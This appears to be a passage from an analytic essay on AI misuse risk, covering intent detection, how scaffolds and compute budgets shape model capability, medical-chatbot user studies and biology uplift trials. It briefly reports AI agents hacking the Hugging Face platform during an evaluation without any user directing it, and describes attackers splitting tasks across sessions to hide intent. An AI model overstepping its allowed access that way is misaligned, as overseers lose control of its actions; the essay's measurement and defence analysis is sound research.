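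*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) lists more places to intervene. Developers can control what goes into the training data, change the weights or internal representations afterwards, or put guardrails around the finished system. The paper recommends combining all three because each fails in different ways. Leaving knowledge out of the training data means the model doesn't have to judge anyone's intent, but honest users lose that knowledge too. Developers already combine measures. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) listed alignment, isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

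Another reply is that some requests are harmful in almost every context. A complete recipe for making a virus more deadly has very few innocent uses outside a small number of laboratories, so refusing to provide one would block little legitimate work. This reply widens the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, but it is consistent with their biology example, because they claim only that *most* of the questions would be ordinary. An attacker can divide the recipe into ordinary questions, but a novice may not know how to do that or how to put the answers together.

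### When the model receives more context

The 2024 essay mostly describes a model that receives one request at a time. Models now also work as agents in long sessions, with memory of earlier work and access to files and tools, so they receive much more of the context. Narayanan and Kapoor addressed this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They agreed that a model with extensive access to a user's personal information could judge intent better, but argued that this access would give data thieves a new target and break the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

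That is a good objection to collecting personal data to judge people. It has less force when users have already given an agent access to their files so it can do its work.

A more general difficulty is that the attacker chooses what the model receives. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a phishing operation in which only the attacker's own code connects the steps, so the model writing the email has no information about the rest. This is still possible, but it has become harder. An attacker who wants one agent to do everything, from reading profiles to logging in to accounts, has to let it handle the stolen passwords. To hide the purpose, he must split the work between sessions and join the pieces himself, which takes skill and some of the labour the agent was saving him.

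A longer session probably helps a model recognise unskilled attackers. It does not help much with the hardest cases, because a security tester hired to break into a company takes the same steps as a criminal hacker. The difference is that the tester has the owner's permission, which anyone can claim to have. Checking that claim requires information from outside the session, such as verification of who the customer is.

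### Whether the model adds danger

The seven steps do not cover how much help the model gives. Even if no model can judge intent, models may still add a great deal of danger, just as an excellent photocopier makes a forger more dangerous even though it cannot tell a forger from a shopkeeper.

The biology example mixes the two issues. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a bioterrorist's questions look like any biologist's, which is a point about intent. They also say that information on creating pathogens is readily available online and that the hard parts come later, which is a claim about how much models add to what a bioterrorist could already do. The second claim is empirical and may stop being true as models improve.

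By May 2026 they had softened their position. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that AI may lower some information barriers, but that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Developers had become more worried. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and other developers could not rule out such help from their own systems.

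These statements describe what tests suggested or failed to rule out, and they do not show that novices succeeded in a laboratory. The 2024 claim that the information adds little now looks too strong. It is less clear whether models also help much with the laboratory work, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right that this is the more important question.

Their estimate for hacking held up less well. In 2024 they cited their own analysis that open models' ability to find software flaws automatically added little risk. In the May 2026 essay they conceded that language models bring real improvements, but pointed out that defenders had long had "superhuman" tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.

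Hundreds of OpenAI agents were then reported to have hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no malicious user involved. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) called offensive hacking an urgent risk because agents can carry it out autonomously. They admitted underestimating how quickly such abilities could improve. They still thought companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents from outside than on aligning them.

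That last position is consistent, because the case for outside defences never depended on models being weak. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues for similar defences while accepting that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier. She thinks models able to help novices create known pathogens are already in sight, but that the cost of matching any given level of ability falls too quickly for anyone to keep it from spreading for long. She would use the delay before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies secure their networks. She warns that this may not be enough if AI advances very fast.

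If a model does add a lot of danger, its inability to detect intent makes the developer's problem harder, because refusals will not separate attackers from honest users. The developer therefore has to rely on defences outside the model, leave the dangerous ability out, or not release the model. To choose between these, the developer needs to know how much the model can do.

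## How scaffolds, tools and computing budget change what a fixed model can do

What a model can do depends partly on its scaffold, the software that runs it, and on how much computing its user pays for. With the same weights, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% in one scaffold and 31% in another on GAIA, a test that combines web searches with reasoning. These scores come from *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)*, the model's entry on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues run as a public comparison of AI agents. A developer therefore can't rely on a single score to judge what a model can do before releasing it.

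### One agent run, step by step

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that crashes whenever it opens an empty file. SWE-bench, a family of tests that many researchers use, consists of real bug reports of this kind, and an agent passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated checks. A typical run goes roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffold | Writes a prompt with the bug report, some general instructions and a list of tools |
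| 2 | Model | Produces some reasoning and a command that searches the code for the part that opens files |
| 3 | Scaffold | Finds the command in the text, runs it, shortens the result and adds it to the prompt |
| 4 | Model | Produces a command that changes two lines of code |
| 5 | Scaffold | Makes the change or, if the command contains a mistake, returns an error message, retries or ends the run |
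| 6 | Scaffold | When the prompt gets too long, deletes old parts or has the model summarise them |
| 7 | Model | Produces a message that the repair is finished |
| 8 | Scaffold | Accepts the repair, or runs some checks and returns the failures for another attempt |

The model retains nothing between steps except what the scaffold puts in the next prompt. The model generates ideas for repairing the program, while the scaffold controls how much of the code the model receives, what happens after a mistake, and how long the run lasts.

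Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, describe a long agent run as a control loop, much as Leveson would. At each step, the state *s* is everything the scaffold has stored. The scaffold selects part of it, *c(s)*, as the prompt. The model produces an action *a* from that prompt alone, and the scaffold combines the action and its result into the next state. They conclude that the reliability of a long run is a property of the scaffold. Reliability here covers whether the run keeps moving towards its goal, how quickly relevant information drops out of the prompt, and how many steps pass between an error and its correction.

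That conclusion is too strong. In many scaffolds the model writes the summary in step 6, and a better model will leave less out. A better model may also notice at step 4 that its own change is wrong, before the scaffold has checked anything. Listing which component performs each step therefore does not settle how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the scaffold.

### Five ways to improve a finished model

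The loop above is one of the things people can add to a model after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the techniques of the time, which it called post-training enhancements, and sorted them into five kinds. The individual techniques are now dated, but the way the paper measured them is still useful.

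The difficulty was that every technique came with its own test. Nobody can say whether 10 points on a mathematics test are worth more than 10 points on a vocabulary test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into the main training. If P(C) is the score of a plain model trained with compute C, and P\*(C) is the score of the same model with the enhancement, then the compute-equivalent gain is the factor g for which

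P(g × C) = P\*(C)

In words, a plain model would need g times the training compute to match the enhanced one.

Davidson and colleagues use Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), as their example for tools. Its developers gave it extra training so that it could call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. This took about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, a plain model with 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much training compute, so g was more than 20. This is only a lower bound, because an exact figure would require a plain model that scored the same as Toolformer. On another set of questions, Toolformer beat only a model with about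 7 times its training compute, so g was more than 7 there.

The table gives one example of each kind. The last column shows how much more the model costs to run with the enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Gain on one test | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
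| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Scaffolding | An agent that gives sub-tasks to copies of itself | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | Rating 100 candidate answers and submitting the best | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 | about 10% | unchanged |

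Prompting and scaffolding do not change the model's weights. The other three kinds often involve some further training, so strictly speaking they produce a new model, though it is almost the same as the old one.

An enhancement can have a large g because extra training compute helps little on the test, even if the enhancement itself is not powerful. Suppose that on some test every tenfold increase in training compute raises a plain model's score by 10 points. An enhancement that adds 7 points then matches a 10^0.7-fold increase in compute, so its g is about 5. If a tenfold increase raises the score by only 5 points on another test, the same 7 points correspond to a g of 10^1.4, or about 25. Training a model to follow instructions had a g of more than 3,900 on a test of following instructions, but brought no gain on many other language tests.

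Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and most cost very little. They ran no experiments, though, and had little confidence in any single estimate. They put the cost of the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million; 1% of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. People who could never train such a model can afford to improve one, and a law that classifies models by training compute alone does not account for these improvements.

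Some enhancements also let a model do things that no amount of training could. Davidson and colleagues mention connecting a model to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals. The weights may supply all the knowledge of chemistry, but the model cannot make the chemical without the equipment.

### The same model in different scaffolds

By 2025, researchers were asking how much scaffolds matter for agents on long tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On three of the tests, they could compare a task-specific scaffold with a general-purpose one.

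Models usually scored higher in specialised scaffolds than in the general one. They did so in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published papers from their code. OpenAI's small model o4-mini completed 54% of the repairs in a specialised scaffold and 6% in the general one. But on GAIA, the test of web research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 75% in the general scaffold and 31% in one meant for research.

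A scaffold that suits one model may not suit another. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the specialised scaffold and Sonnet 4.5 scored 38%. In *Claude Code*, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, the leaderboard lists Sonnet 4.5 at 62% and Opus 4.1 at 42%. The test has 45 papers, so a few points of these differences may be luck, but probably not all of them. On a web-browsing test, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another.

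Part of the explanation is that things go wrong in the test environment. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of runs from three tests, and found that in roughly 40% of the failed tasks the model had met some obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A failure caused by such an obstacle is weak evidence about the model's abilities.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, examined which parts of a scaffold help. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold in which the model does little more than issue commands, and added one part at a time. They used ProgramBench as the test, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which it can run to find out what it does.

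One test used two of the strongest Chinese models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tools for reading, editing and finding files added 4.6 points to Qwen's score and 3.5 to DeepSeek's. Helper agents with jobs designed for this test, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the old one's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helper agents with generic jobs, such as designing the software's architecture, lowered both scores. Automatically shortening the prompt also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, although it at least halved the text the models had to read. The shortened prompts had probably lost details that the models needed later.

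Using all the scaffold parts together, including the harmful ones, raised the Qwen model's score from 42.9 to 50.3 and the DeepSeek model's from 45.1 to 51.4. The two models were about 2 points apart in the minimal scaffold, so the scaffold mattered more than the choice between these models.

Records of individual runs suggest why. When recreating jq, a data-processing tool, the Qwen model in the minimal scaffold ran the original program 133 times without finding out enough about its main functions, and its version passed 25% of the checks. In the full scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. With a calendar program, the model explored too little in the minimal scaffold, running the original only 3 times and passing 62% of the checks, compared with 45 times and 75% in the full scaffold. The full scaffold made the model's exploration less extreme in both directions.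 Presumably the model's general ability to write such programs was the same throughout.

### Dividing the credit

It is tempting to ask what share of an agent's performance comes from the model and what share from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues do this with a standard statistical method. They take a table of scores, with models in the rows and scaffolds in the columns, and split the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their overall average) into three parts:

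total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the scaffold averages + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains. It is large when some scaffolds suit particular models, as they seem to on CORE-Bench Hard.

Among their evidence are two models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, both of which lost 34 points on SWE-bench Verified Mini when they moved from the specialised scaffold, SWE-Agent, to the general one. ("Medium" is a setting for how much GPT-5 reasons before it answers.)

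| | SWE-Agent | General scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

The model averages are each 11 points from the overall average of 40, which gives a variance of 11², or 121. The scaffold averages are each 17 points from 40, which gives 17², or 289. The four scores are 28, 6, 6 and 28 points from 40, so their variance is 410. Since 121 and 289 add up to 410, there is no interaction between model and scaffold. The scaffold accounts for about 70% of the variance and the model for about 30%.

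GPT-5's scores are in the table that Kapoor and colleagues published. That table does not include Sonnet 4.5, so its scores come from its entry on the leaderboard's website. These four scores are weak evidence, because each comes from 50 tasks, usually with a single run, which makes the typical error from chance alone about 7 points. Both models lost exactly 34 points, which is surely a coincidence.

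The choice of models matters even more. For Claude Opus 4.1 at its high reasoning setting (54 in SWE-Agent, 46 in the general scaffold) and the older DeepSeek V3 (24 and 10), the same calculation attributes 89% of the variation in scores to the model and 10% to the scaffold. Using all 13 model settings in the published table that ran in both scaffolds, it attributes 41% to the scaffold, 43% to the model and 16% to the interaction. Zhang and colleagues write that the gaps between scaffolds were much larger than the spread between models in either scaffold. This is true of the pair compared earlier, which are 22 points apart, but not of the whole table, where SWE-Agent's scores run from 0 to 54.

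Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models with three scaffolds on 100 software repairs, with two runs each. The bare scaffold had no retries or checks. The second shortened the prompt and retried failed commands. The full scaffold also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state after an error. Between the bare and full scaffolds, the success rate rose from 52.5% to 65.5% for GLM-5.1, from 55% to 63.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 52% to 60.5% for Kimi K2.6. Within any one scaffold, the best and worst models were at most 5 points apart. The variance between scaffolds was on average 7.8 times the variance between models. Under the formula, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the total, the model for 3%, and the interaction for the rest.

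Zhang and colleagues chose these three models because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were nearly the same. With models this similar, scaffolds would be expected to explain most of the differences in performance, so the result doesn't show how much the choice of model matters in general. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and they do not expect the ratio of 7.8 to be universal. They also report that the ranking of two models flipped between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons, but three of those flips depend on a gap of half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

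The restricted claim is useful to a company choosing between three similar models, because the company should probably spend more time on its scaffold than on the choice of model. The claim doesn't apply when a government wants to know whether this year's best model is more dangerous than last year's, because those models are not similar. The experiment gives no evidence that the model matters little in that comparison. A share of variance always describes a particular collection of models and scaffolds, so no experiment of this kind could establish that danger in general comes 70% from the scaffold and 30% from the model.

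### Whether better models need scaffolds less

The strongest evidence against the importance of scaffolds is that their benefits shrink as models get stronger. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a much more elaborate scaffold, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength. On 300 software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro it was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. They found the same trend in public results for Claude models, where one elaborate scaffold beat the minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor.

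In February 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise found no significant gain from two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This seems slightly at odds with the CORE-Bench Hard results, where Sonnet 4.5 scored 24 points higher in Claude Code than in the specialised scaffold. The specialised scaffold may suit Sonnet 4.5 badly, since Opus 4.1 did better in it than in Claude Code.

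Scores on some tests have since risen so high that a better scaffold could add almost nothing. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), three models had passed 96% by 1 September 2026, all in the minimal scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 52.8% in that scaffold in the figures Hu and colleagues use. Most of that improvement must come from the models, because a minimal scaffold has little to improve. This supports the view that abilities belong to models.

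But a test on which all scores are 97% cannot show whether scaffolds still matter for harder work. On ProgramBench and a set of 54 open-ended software tasks, Hu and colleagues found roughly the reverse of the trend in software repairs. The elaborate scaffold did little for weaker models, and only the stronger ones could use it consistently. On ProgramBench, Claude Code added 9.5 points to the strongest Qwen model's score.

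Hu and colleagues suggest that software repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, which developers have probably also trained their models to carry out. If so, a scaffold makes up for what a model lacks, and stops helping with a task once models can do it unaided. It still helps with tasks at the edge of a model's ability, provided the model is good enough to use it. A long attack on an unfamiliar network is probably more like building a program from scratch than a routine repair, so the disappearance of scaffold gains on SWE-bench is only weak evidence that scaffolds won't help models hack.

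### How much computing the model gets

Even a fixed model in a fixed scaffold gets better results if it is allowed to work for longer. The amount of work is usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the British government's AI Security Institute, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. All six used the same simple scaffold, in which the model summarised the earlier part of the prompt when it grew too long and could submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts the scaffold told it whether an answer was right.

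| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
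| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Models varied widely around the averages for mathematics and the expert exam, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems. The gains for software are small partly because testers already allow large budgets there. On HealthBench, by contrast, 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. Perhaps a model either has the medical knowledge or lacks it, though McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold might have got better results from the same models.

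In the hacking tests, most models were still improving when their budgets ran out. McFadyen and colleagues reused the institute's results from 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The institute had also run five models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and three were still improving at the end. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability early, while Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. A tester who stopped at a small budget would have underestimated most of these models, because the score would have depended as much on the budget as on the model.

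Larger budgets also made newer models look better relative to older ones. On all six tests where McFadyen and colleagues could check, the newer models solved tasks that the older ones could not, and on five of them they also solved such tasks more consistently, though they did not always use fewer tokens. As models improve, elaborate scaffolds seem to matter less for familiar tasks, but the budget may matter more, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss a growing part of what new models can do.

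This does not contradict Kapoor and colleagues' finding that a higher reasoning setting brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons. For Anthropic's models, the high setting was only 4,096 reasoning tokens, far below budgets of several million.

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when it received feedback on whether each one was right, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9 points are generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was correct, whereas a student with no answer key would have to guess which of 12 answers to hand in.

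A hacker can usually tell whether an attack on a computer has worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the result, such as running the code. The version of the test that gives more feedback is therefore the realistic one for hacking. In biology, an attacker would have to check a protocol in a laboratory, which is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so the version with less feedback is probably more realistic.

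### The capability envelope

If a model's results vary this much with the scaffold and the budget, one could give up on the idea that the model has a definite ability. A better response is to define the ability as the best result within reach. A model's capability envelope for some task is the highest score it gets over all the scaffolds and budgets that a particular actor could afford. For a model M and an actor A,

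E(M, A) = the maximum of score(M, s, b)

over every scaffold s that A can obtain or build and every budget b that A can pay.

The actor is part of the definition. The software repairs in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard make a convenient example, because Kapoor and colleagues recorded what each run cost. Dividing by 50 tasks gives a cost per repair. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash took about 9 cents per repair in SWE-Agent, and o4-mini took about $5. (The figures leave out discounts for text that the model has already processed, so the true costs were somewhat lower.)

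| Actor | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per task, both scaffolds | 24% | no run this cheap |
| $6 per task, both scaffolds | 24% | 54% |
| $6 per task, general scaffold only | 2% | 6% |

o4-mini is clearly the more capable model for anyone with $6 per repair and a good scaffold. At 50 cents per repair, Gemini did better in the recorded runs, although an o4-mini run that stopped early might have fixed a few programs. Both models are nearly useless without the specialised scaffold. Which one is better at repairing software therefore depends on the user's budget and scaffold.

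Once the actor is fixed, however, the envelope can reasonably be called a property of the model. Everything else in the definition stays the same, so if two models have different envelopes for the same actor, the difference comes from their weights.

Judging a model by its best result over all possible scaffolds and budgets, without specifying an actor, would count almost every model as capable of almost everything. A scaffold could contain the answer, for example. One that contained a complete attack program would make a very weak model look like an expert hacker. Kapoor and colleagues found a mild case of this in a customer-service test whose official scaffold included examples from the test itself. They discovered the problem only after spending about $1,000 on runs they had to discard. To exclude such cases, testers can run a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If it does nearly as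 well, the ability comes mostly from the scaffold.

How dangerous a model appears also depends on how many attempts the computing budget allows. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at an attack, the attempts are independent, and the attacker can tell which one worked. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. With an unlimited budget, even a program that guessed passwords at random would eventually get in. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a problem will often misunderstand it again. Still, weights that look harmless in a single attempt can look dangerous over 300.

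The number of attempts also depends on the target. An attacker looking for a flaw in a widely used program can install a copy and test it repeatedly, whereas one attacking a live network may get only one chance before the defenders notice. A description of the attacker therefore has to include what they can practise on, as well as their money and software.

The envelope makes the earlier comparison between the hard disk and the valve, whose edge cuts under ordinary conditions, more precise. A model is dangerous in itself to the extent that even actors with little money, no special scaffold and only a few attempts can get a harmful result from it. If only an intelligence agency could get that result, by building its own scaffold and spending millions, most of the danger lies with the agency, although the model still contributes something a weaker one would not. McFadyen and colleagues similarly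 recommend reporting results over a range of budgets, because the high end shows what well-resourced actors could achieve and the low end shows what is accessible to everyone else.

Nobody can measure everything a fixed model can do across all scaffolds, tools and computing budgets. Each test covers one scaffold and one budget, so its result is a lower bound that a better scaffold may soon raise. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which an automated search for a better scaffold raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77%. People who design dangerous-capability tests therefore have to decide how hard to search for better scaffolds before trusting a low score.

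An actor can also do more with a model when its price falls, even if nobody improves the model or its tools. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same money soon bought five times as many tokens. A developer who had found at release that o3 was harmless if used by someone with $100 would have had to check again, because that person could now do what had previously cost $500.

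## How users and interfaces change the harm a model does

A capability envelope describes the best result an actor could get from a model, and most people get much less. When someone uses a chat model, they ask a question, the model answers, they interpret the answer, and they act on it. Knowledge can be lost at each of these steps, and occasionally the person adds some. For the same weights, how much of the model's knowledge gets through depends on who is asking and what the interface lets them do.

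### The chatbot and the patient

Some of the clearest measurements of these losses come from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

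Three groups could each consult one 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group produced 600 answers. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
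| Model, in conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant, after that conversation | under 34.5% |
| Participant in the control group | about 48% at most |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, was 1.45 to 2.13.

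The models scored about 26 points lower when they talked to a participant. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out information the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of the bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

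In about half of the remaining cases, participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so choosing at random from the suggestions would have worked almost as well. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Using a chatbot also made people worse at identifying what was wrong.

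The models' own scores were poor predictors of this. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored under 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but it did well on different scenarios than real people did. These were 2024 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to know more medicine, but think it unclear whether that will help real users.

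Models also add harm through their answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed 888 answers from four public chatbots to the same 222 questions. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 43.2% of Llama's, and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13% across the chatbots. Since the questions were identical, the differences come from the chatbots. Whether an unsafe answer injures anyone still depends on the patient, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study did not reliably follow even good advice.

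When a user gets less from a model than it is capable of, the shortfall is disappointing in a clinic but protects other people if the user is trying to make a weapon.

### Novices in the laboratory and at the screen

Several groups have tried to measure how much these losses protect against biological weapons. They look for uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as an increase in what people can do because they have access to AI. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 on its own outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on a later laboratory trial.

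Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Half had AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. They worked for eight weeks without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

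In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices only on computer-based work, which consisted of hard biology questions and design and programming tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without AI.

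| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions | up to 13 hours on a task |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Success without AI | 6.6% finished the core tasks | about 5% accuracy |
| Success with AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks | over 17% accuracy |
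| Effect of AI (95% interval) | 0.79 times the success rate (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 times the odds (2.63 to 6.87) |

The 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

The laboratory result is much less precise, and its interval is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%, but only 9 of the 153 people finished. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

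Partial results favoured AI slightly. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, though chance could just about explain the difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

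### Clumsy hands or bad advice

The results differ partly because a computer task ends with an answer, which a language model can produce, while a laboratory task requires somebody to handle physical material correctly for days. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of what they needed was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

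An uplift figure also depends on what people can do without AI. In one of Zhang, Knight and colleagues' task sets, everyone received the published paper on which the task was based. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%, which is no real difference. The same models seem to have added nothing once the control group had the crucial information, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the result.

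Hong and colleagues suspected that novices lacked the background to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and concluded that the models deserved more of the blame. One laboratory task began with choosing materials and a method, which took no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people started the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

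The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. The 41% is an upper estimate because the people who chose well were probably also more careful at the bench. Even so, much of the failure happened before anyone needed laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. Repeating the trial with those models could well show more uplift.

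The British AI Security Institute's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. The institute checked the plans in a laboratory, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn biosecurity professionals against treating lack of laboratory experience as a defence, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

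People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two February studies, suggests that they may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices underestimates how much the same model helps someone who dropped out of a biology degree.

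None of these figures measures harm. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely.

### Image editing in public replies

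In these studies, people mostly consulted a model in private and then decided what to do. On the social network X, by contrast, people could ask xAI's chatbot Grok for an image in the middle of a public conversation. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users had Grok turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images.

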